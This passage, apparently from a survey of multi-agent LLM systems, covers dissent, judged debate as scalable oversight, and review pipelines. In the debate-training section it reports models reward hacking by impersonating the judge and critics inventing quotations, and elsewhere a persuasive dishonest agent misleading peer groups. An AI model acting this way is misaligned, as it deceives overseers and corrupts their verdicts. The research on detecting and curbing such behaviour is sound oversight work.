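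The prompt added 1.7 points with voting and 3.0 points with scoring. Replacing voting with scoring added 7.4 points without the prompt and 8.7 points with it, so scoring accounts for most of the gain. Part of its advantage may come from settling ties, which are common in groups of four and which voting breaks arbitrarily. The comparison also doesn't show how well Qwen2.5-72B, a far stronger model than its teammate, would have done alone.

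Scoring doesn't protect a group whose agents conform anyway, because the rule rewards a switch made under pressure as much as one made for a good reason. In the party problem from Wynn and colleagues' debates, the right answer, 10, starts with 40 points and the wrong answer, 8, starts with 20. When agent B switches from 10 to 8, the right answer falls to 40 + 10 − 12.5 = 37.5 points and the wrong answer rises to 20 + 15 + 10 = 45, which puts it ahead. Agent A's later switch increases that lead.

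The prompt against conformity also had drawbacks. On one mathematics benchmark, it made weaker agents too stubborn to adopt correct reasoning from their peers. On the logic and knowledge questions, the ordinary prompt did better when combined with scoring. Cui and colleagues think agents without the relevant knowledge switched answers more or less at random when they had to judge for themselves, and would have done better to follow the group.

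### Training an agent to slow the others down

*FREE-MAD* and the Catfish Agent use prompts to produce dissent. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) instead trained an agent to create what they call friction. When two members of a group hold contradictory beliefs about the task, the agent asks the group to stop and reconsider them, without giving an answer itself. The Catfish Agent, by contrast, looks for agreement reached too easily.

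To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o play a group of people working on the Wason card puzzle. At each turn, GPT-4o also identified a disagreement, wrote several possible interventions, continued the conversation after each one, and rated how much each had helped. The researchers paired the best intervention with the worst, and also changed the letters and numbers on the cards to create more pairs, for a total of about 68,000. They then trained Llama-3-8B to prefer the better interventions, using a method that takes the disagreement into account.

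The researchers then added this agent to groups of GPT-4o-mini agents and compared it with agents trained from the same model in five other ways. Groups with the friction agent chose the right cards 48.5% of the time, while groups with the other agents did so between 35.2% and 41.8% of the time. The comparison shows which training method worked best, but not how much better a group does with such an agent than without one.

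In a second test, the group members were told to acknowledge the interventions but not act on them. Groups with the friction agent scored even higher, at 52.6%, compared with 47.4% for the best alternative. Nath and colleagues see this as a sign that the method still works when others reinterpret or ignore advice. The result also suggests that the specific advice was not the main source of the benefit. A reminder to think again may help even if the listener rejects its content.

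Making agents change their minds more often did not necessarily make them more accurate. In the first test, the agent that caused the most changes of mind had one of the lower accuracy scores among the six when each card was scored separately, because many of the changes were for the worse. Nath and colleagues saw a similar problem in another task, in which a group works out the weights of coloured blocks. Groups with one of the alternative agents agreed on more facts than groups with the friction agent, but on average 16.6% of those facts were wrong, compared with 7.1% for groups with the friction agent.

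### Can a prompt produce genuine dissent?

One weakness of human devil's advocates is that everyone at the meeting knows who is playing the role. In an AI group, a developer can easily avoid this by hiding an agent's instructions from the others. A version of Nemeth's experiment could test whether models discount objections from an agent they know is playing the role. A developer would show agents the same objection, telling some that the objector believes it and others that the objector was told to disagree.

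However, hiding the role could make matters worse, because the other agents would take the objections as sincere. In the earlier example, a sincere colleague's objection lowered the chance that a plan was sound from 70% to 37%. If the objector disagrees with everything and the others don't know it, they will lose confidence in good plans as readily as in bad ones, even though its objections are not evidence of a flaw.

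An agent that is also allowed to agree comes closer to a genuine dissenter, because its objections depend on what it finds. The Catfish Agent can decide not to intervene, and Smit and colleagues' second debater could accept most answers. But an objector with the same model and evidence as the other agents will often share their mistake, and giving it a different personality does little to change that.

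An agent with different information has a reason to disagree even if it isn't assigned that role. The extract in Business Standard recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. In the hidden-profile tasks, each agent had a fact that could justify an objection. One adversarial agent helped GPT-4.1 groups in these tasks and harmed Gemini-2.5-Flash groups. Adding a different model can also produce genuine dissent, though less often than a developer might hope, because models make many of the same errors.

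A developer can look for genuine dissent before assigning any, by first collecting each agent's answer separately. If one agent disagrees, the system can prompt it to defend its answer, much as Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey formed groups whose members already disagreed. If all the agents agree, the developer can query another model, or give one agent evidence that the others have not seen. An assigned dissenter is then a last resort, for when a missed error would be serious enough to justify some false alarms.

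Genuine dissent can lose some of its value when an AI agent passes it on. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups of people, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. In one condition, an AI agent regularly raised its own counterarguments, and the junior members were more satisfied and found the atmosphere more flexible. In another, the junior members could also send the agent private objections, which it reworded and presented as its own to protect them. They took part more, but felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied.

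## Opposing debaters before a judge

In judged debate, two agents compete to convince a neutral judge, who decides alone, whereas a group with an assigned dissenter decides together. Because the debaters are opponents, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge needs only enough skill to recognize which of them has done so.

The judge in Liang and colleagues' debates often ran on the same model as the debaters. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate with a weaker judge, such as a person, to train AI systems that are better than people at a task. Each debater states an answer, and the two take turns making short statements. The judge rewards the one who gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something it believes is false.

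### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16. Bob knows that there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can add, and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check them all. The debaters therefore keep halving the range:

1. Alice divides her total into four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure.
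2. She claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again challenges the second figure.
3. She claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the claim about 14 and 15.
4. She claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob challenges 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice's parts have to add up to her total, so a false total always leaves a false part for Bob to challenge. If she had told the truth, any challenge from Bob would have failed. A dispute about the primes below one billion would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still check only one number.

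*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute over a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle this by checking which version the live system runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

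### What perfect debaters could achieve

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to work out how far debate could expand the range of questions a weak judge can decide. Their judge runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one agent gives it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify even when they are hard to find. Now let Alice make a statement x about a question q and let Bob reply with y. Alice can win if

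∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where H is the judge's verdict. In words, there is a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short, because every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this kind. Counting primes is one example, and finding the best move in a board game with a limited number of turns is another.

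The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy for what debate might do with people and real AI systems.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change that digit during the debate, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

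### When neither side can find the flaw

The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The main objection concerns obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. Bob learns from a quick test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits her claim into two parts, that the number has no factor below a certain size and that it has none above that size. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number, and that may be beyond any computer he has. If he challenges a true part, Alice can defend it and win. After ten splits, he would need to have guessed right ten times in a row, a chance of about one in a thousand.

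Here Bob could explain the quick test to the judge, but a dispute about physics or a business plan may have no such shortcut. A long, correct argument can also look just like an obfuscated one, because in both cases one debater defends every step and the other insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

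Their remedy, prover-estimator debate, changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She gains only by finding a real error in his estimates. In the factoring example, Bob can give each part a probability of 50%. If Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, she can't tell which estimate is too high, so on average she gains almost nothing by lying.

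Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if she can find a stable argument made of claims she can settle. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly affect its conclusion.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 independent steps that must all be right. If each step is 99% likely to be right, the conclusion is 82% likely, but at 95% each this falls to 36%. Bob could therefore defeat a correct argument of this kind by doubting every step a little. If the conclusion needs only 11 of 20 independent pieces of evidence to be right, it is almost certain whether each piece is 99% or 95% likely. A coder could therefore defend a program by citing many tests, none of them essential. The protocol rejects true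 claims that have no stable argument. This makes it less useful but doesn't lead it to accept false claims.

Three of the researchers later found and corrected an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the guarantee is still limited because it holds on average rather than for every question and relies on a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier protocols did.

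### Early experiments with AI debaters

It is hard to test how people would judge an AI system far more capable than they are. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the debaters information the judge lacked. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and software marked quotations as genuine if they matched the story.

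In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. The researchers assigned this adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating 16 arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made the judge more accurate because it helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent. Making a single adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate.

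*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate would still help when nothing was hidden from the judge. It used nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but the adviser was easy to beat because it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Debate helped judges do better than they did alone mainly when only the debaters could read the source text. Judges who could read the text themselves did better still. On text questions without a hidden source, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage and Gemini Pro 1.0 no clear one. It made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate, perhaps because the debaters were the same model and their arguments added little. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, also did better alone.

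The researchers then looked at cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges found a single adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When there was an opponent, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. This tradeoff is worthwhile when a system's errors are serious and a developer can tolerate some false alarms.

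### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

Experiments from 2026 are a better guide to current systems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed an answer and a copy of it acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids.

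The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
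| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains for the first three pairs were statistically significant and came mainly from the judge getting better at recognising wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having a better critic from the effect of the judge checking its claims, because the two always appeared together.

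Rebuttals added almost nothing, since judges did about as well after reading one opening statement from the critic as after a full debate. Replacing the critic with a second independent adviser didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit probably came from the critic's checking rather than the extra text.

Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe what they wanted to hear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could change their minds about little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, and each judge chose between the statements before and after the debate.

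| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. A single adviser didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would score 50% and the people who read debates started below that.

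Groups of judges did better when their members voted separately. Among people, the accuracy of the majority view rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In another condition, letting people discuss the debate left their accuracy almost unchanged. Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus, and judges in the minority were far more likely to change their answers than those in the majority. A panel can therefore reintroduce the conformity that a separate judge was meant to prevent.

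### Training the debaters

All these experiments prompted existing models to debate. Training gives debaters opposing rewards, which the economic theory of advocates requires and a prompt can't supply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

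In ordinary training, the model's reward depended on whether the judge accepted its solution. The model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, a problem known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The model did not develop this trick as a solver in debate training, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

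The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the known answers. Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate but fell in ordinary training. This result is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

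The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They also told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because its reward favoured objecting. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

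It is uncertain how well debate will work when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. The gap between the models was 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player in chess would be expected to win about ten games in eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in the other games. These rates fell further for stronger systems.

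### When persuasion beats truth

Khan and colleagues found that persuasive skill helped judges reach the right answer when two equally skilled debaters opposed each other. When only one agent is trying to persuade, that skill can instead lead a group to wrong answers. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, put one persuasive, dishonest agent into groups that otherwise debated in good faith. The agent lowered the groups' accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Neither adding agents or rounds nor using simple defensive prompts reliably protected the groups.

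An agent can mislead the others without being dishonest. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict. A judge can be misled in the same way, so an opponent protects the judge only if it is skilled enough to expose the mistake and can give the judge something to check.

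### Choosing between a judge and a group of peers

Judged debate should do better than peer debate when whoever needs the answer can't work it out but can check specific claims about it, such as whether a quotation is accurate or whether a test makes a program fail. It also suits cases where one agent may gain from misleading the others, because peer debate assigns nobody to oppose that agent. Few experiments compare the two designs directly, so this advice is based mostly on how the designs work.

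Peer debate or a simple vote makes more sense when the agents are about equally capable and nobody outside the group has to be convinced. If a judge knows only as much as the debaters, they may do nothing but talk the judge out of correct answers, as in Smit and colleagues' medical tests.

A judge gains nothing from a debate if it could reasonably read the evidence itself, or if the critic is no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Debate also fails if the judge can't follow the arguments or doesn't check them, or if the dispute ends in a claim that nobody can settle. Before running debates, a developer can give the judge and the critic the same mix of right and wrong answers and see which sorts them better. If the critic does, the developer can read the judge's explanations to see whether it tests the critic's counterexamples or only repeats them.

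## What a reviewing agent must get right

A debate judge chooses between two answers, while a reviewer examines one piece of work and either accepts it or explains what is wrong. Another agent must then revise any rejected work. Review improves the result only if the reviewer detects errors and accepts correct work, the other agent acts on valid criticism, and the revision fixes the answer. All four conditions were met in the bill-splitting example, where the reviewer caught the missing cent and then accepted the corrected program.

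### Counting repairs and damage

The effect of a review on accuracy is

net gain = (share wrong × detection × repair) − (share right × false rejection × damage).

Detection is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and repair is the share of those rejected answers that end up right. False rejection is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects, and damage is the share of those rejected answers that end up wrong. Repair and damage both depend on uptake, the share of rejected answers that the agent changes, because a rejection has no effect if the agent ignores it. If an agent changes 80% of the wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and 62.5% of the new answers are right, repair is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

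Suppose a reviewer has a detection rate of 0.8, a repair rate of 0.5, a false rejection rate of 0.1 and a damage rate of 0.5. The table shows what happens to 100 answers on a hard task and on an easy one.

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the start | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer rejects | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong answers that become right | 16 | 4 |
| Right answers the reviewer rejects | 6 of 60 | 9 of 90 |
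| Right answers that become wrong | 3 | 4.5 |
| Net gain | 13 | −0.5 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but when the work is easy, it has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil, as an assigned dissenter does. It would fix as many answers as it spoiled on a task where about 89% of the answers were right at the start.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, does the same calculation with two combined rates. The correction rate is detection times repair, here 0.4, and the corruption rate is false rejection times damage, here 0.05. Review helps if the correction rate divided by the corruption rate, here 8, is greater than the number of right answers per wrong one. This reviewer therefore helps when 75% of answers are right, a ratio of 3, but does net harm when 95% are right, a ratio of 19. A reviewer has to be much more careful as the work it reviews gets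 better.

Reitich applied this to a test by Jie Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school mathematics problems and then reviewed its own answers. Afterwards only 183 were right. With only nine wrong answers to fix, GPT-4 must have made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. In another version of the test, it revised only the answers the researchers knew to be wrong and fixed four of the nine. GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes, but it couldn't reliably tell which answers needed fixing.

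The formula is exact when all the rates come from the same set of answers. It predicts the result on a new task only if the rates stay the same, and they may not, because errors on hard tasks can also be harder to find and fix. If detection fell to 0.4 and repair to 0.2 on the hard task above, the reviewer would gain 3.2 correct answers and lose 3.

The errors that better models make may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often fix a calculation error by checking its arithmetic, but if it set up the problem wrongly, it needs a new approach. Over three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68%, while DeepSeek's levelled off at 20% after the first round.

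Many revisions replace one mistake with another. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested five models that debated with copies of themselves or reviewed their own work. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, so a high rate of wrong revisions isn't always harmful. In debates on very hard competition problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's new answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. On easier competition problems, 79% were wrong, and its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.9%.

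### Good criticism that changes nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a team that had a specialised reviewer with a group that discussed its answers openly. The study used 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems in ten tiers of difficulty, and every agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, an executor solved it, and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back. The executor received the reviewer's criticism in a separate advice field and could leave its answer unchanged. In the open discussion, three peers saw one shared answer, and any of them could reject or revise it. The group submitted the answer only after all three approved it.

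Both teams and a single agent could submit up to three answers to each problem. After a wrong answer, an evaluator with the answer key told them it was wrong and gave a hint.

| | Right on first attempt | Right within three attempts | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
| Pipeline with reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

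On the two easiest tiers, where the single agent eventually solved 93% to 99% of the problems, the teams did at most about two percentage points better. On tiers 6 to 9, where the single agent solved 61% to 69%, the teams did roughly 10 to 20 points better. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, since the teams used at least eight times as many tokens.

This pattern only partly fits the net-gain formula. Before submitting, the pipeline turned 11.0% of its wrong answers into right ones and 3.5% of its right answers into wrong ones. At those rates, review would do harm once more than 76% of the answers were right. For the open discussion, the rates were 25.7% and 6.5%, which would put the threshold at 80%. In the easiest tiers, the teams' first attempts were about as accurate as the single agent's, although by the formula they should have been worse, since a single attempt by the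 model succeeded on 87% to 93% of those problems. Reviewers probably make fewer false objections on easy problems, which would make review safer there than a constant rate implies.

The next table compares the two teams at each step of review.

| | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that a reviewer rejected | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Rejections that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
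| Valid criticisms that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected wrong answers that became right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Rejected right answers that stayed right | 92.1% | 70.8% |

The second row shows that the pipeline's reviewer was more precise (0.861 against 0.644). Its team was still less accurate, mainly because the executor ignored two thirds of the reviewer's valid criticisms. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. Of every 100 wrong answers, the pipeline's reviewer caught about 75, and the team then fixed about four of those. The peers caught about 87 and fixed about 25. The executor's tendency to ignore criticism also protected right answers that the reviewer had wrongly flagged.

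Comparing reviewers by precision can be misleading, because precision depends on how much of the work is already correct. In the worked example, 32 of the reviewer's 38 rejections on the hard task were valid, a precision of 84%. On the easy task only 8 of 17 were valid (47%), although the reviewer was no less skilled. The peers' answers were right more often on the first attempt, which may explain part of their lower precision.

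Uptake explains only part of the gap between the teams. The peers also detected more errors. Dividing the repair rate by the uptake rate suggests that when a valid criticism changed the answer, the new answer was right about 15% of the time in the pipeline and 31% in the discussion.

Yang and colleagues tried to increase uptake in two ways. When they required the executor to begin with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ...", uptake fell to 20% or less, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could write the sentence and still keep its answer. When they instead put the criticism beside the current answer in the executor's working context, final accuracy rose to 86.3%. But measured uptake was lower than in the original pipeline, so greater uptake can't explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change may have helped the pipeline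 solve some problems before they reached this stage of review.

With a weaker model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, the ranking reversed. On a sample of 835 problems, the pipeline solved 65.6%, the single agent 60.5% and the open discussion 58.7%. The peers still acted on 74.2% of valid criticism, compared with 9.2% for the pipeline's executor. A team whose agents readily accept criticism can therefore do worse than one agent working alone.

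### Choosing a reviewer

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, varied only the reviewer. The executor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same 100 solutions: the executor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. If a reviewer rejected a solution, the executor revised it once.

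| | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Valid rejections that changed the answer | 32 of 41 | 24 of 27 | 0 of 2 |
| Changed wrong answers that became right | 9 of 32 | 12 of 24 | none changed |
| Right answers that became wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

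The model reviewing its own work found the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of its correct answers. For example, it had correctly answered that a problem involved 17 circles. As the reviewer, it cited a theorem about triangles and objected that some of the circles must coincide. It then changed its answer to 7 as the executor.

The team did little damage only because it ignored most of its own false rejections. It kept its answer after 15 of the 18, and in the other three cases the new answer was wrong. If it had spoiled all 18 answers, its final accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below its score without review. A low damage rate therefore does not show that the reviewer is good, and a developer who gets such a team to act on more of its reviews without first checking for false rejections could make it worse.

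gpt-oss-20b found fewer errors but was almost always right when it objected. Its 12-point gain is statistically significant. The six-point gain from self-review isn't, and neither is the difference between the two reviewers' final scores. Their difference in false rejections is much clearer.

A similar pattern appears when developers train models to correct themselves. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), some methods that led to frequent corrections produced lower accuracy than a method that led to fewer, better-chosen ones.

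Tanveer's experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it was more capable, because it came from another developer, or because it was less likely to object. An output limit also cut off 16% of its reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. Counting them this way can only lower the number of errors the model appears to find, but it could also lower its apparent number of false rejections.

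Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the problems itself. As a reviewer, it accepted 98 of the 100 solutions and changed no final answers, while roughly doubling the number of tokens. Its reviews could still sound competent. In one, it repeated the executor's reasoning in polished language and confirmed that the answer was 6, although the correct answer was 133. Another setup might produce different results, because the model saw only the last part of long solutions and mostly returned nothing when given a longer prompt.

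Llama-3.1-8B did no harm because it hardly ever objected. A weak partner that supplies a full answer can do more harm. In one of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading solutions by a Mistral model that was much worse at them. It corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

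A reviewer weaker than the author may still be useful, like the judge in a debate, if it can check work it couldn't do itself, for example by running a program's tests. But a reviewer that has to judge a long proof by reading it may need nearly as much skill as the author.

### Recovering from a faulty agent

Review should be most valuable when an agent makes many mistakes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six multi-agent systems, including CAMEL, MetaGPT and Liang and colleagues' judged debate. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and comparing the quality of two texts. The researchers made an agent faulty either by rewriting its prompt so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. The other agents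 didn't know about the faults.

Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to each other. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where an agent at a higher level receives work from several others. Huang and colleagues think the higher-level agent helps because it can compare different versions of the answer.

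The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because it included only two systems of each kind and the faulty agent had different jobs in them. In a programming team with a linear structure, the faulty agent wrote the code that everyone else depended on, while in the debate it was one of two debaters.

Agents noticed broken syntax more often than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In one example, an agent found a bug but accepted the same code once it contained a comment saying that the bug had been fixed. Obvious errors sometimes improved the result, because an agent that went back to fix one also fixed an earlier mistake nearby.

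Huang and colleagues then tried two kinds of review. They turned the existing agents into challengers by telling them in their prompts that they could question the messages they received. They also added an inspector, a separate agent that read every message and corrected errors before passing it on. The table shows the share of programming problems that one linear team solved.

| | No faulty agent | Faulty prompt | Errors in messages |
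|---|---|---|---|
| No added review | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challengers | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

With a faulty prompt, the two methods together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points the team had lost, or 96.4%. With errors in the messages, they recovered 93%. The 96.4% is the best case and is a share of lost performance, although Huang and colleagues describe it in their summary as a share of errors.

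When no agent was faulty, the same two methods added only 0.6 points, and challengers alone lowered the score by 1.6 points, or two or three problems out of 164. This fits the net-gain formula, since the reviewers had fewer errors to fix and more correct work to spoil. But the experiment probably overstates the benefit of review, because the non-faulty agents could still solve the task. If all the agents share a blind spot, a challenger or inspector on the same model is likely to miss it too.

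### Rewarding useful objections

Training can make a reviewer object too often, as happened to the critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate training. If training penalizes false alarms too heavily, the reviewer may instead learn to accept everything.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model the problem as a game between a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides how often to check them. In the simplest version, the auditor's average gain from a check is

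(share wrong × reward for a catch) − (share right × penalty for a false alarm) − cost of checking.

Suppose an auditor earns 1 point for checking a wrong answer (a catch), loses 0.4 for checking a right one (a false alarm), and loses another 0.3 for every check. If half the answers are wrong, the average gain from a check is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0, so the auditor does equally well whether or not it checks. Once the solver gets 90% of its answers right, each check loses 0.56 on average, and training will lead the auditor to stop checking. To prevent that, the developer would have to raise the reward for a catch above 6.6.

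The solver may have a reason to give wrong answers that look right, for example because earlier training rewarded confident guesses. Suppose such an answer adds 0.5 to its reward and getting caught subtracts 2. The solver then does better by being honest only if the auditor checks more than a quarter of its answers. The solver and auditor are in equilibrium when half the answers are right and the auditor checks a quarter of them.

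If the developer doubles the solver's penalty to 4, the auditor needs to check only an eighth of the answers to keep the solver in balance. The share of right answers stays at one half, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory games, people respond to penalties more than the theory predicts, and models in training may never reach the balance point.

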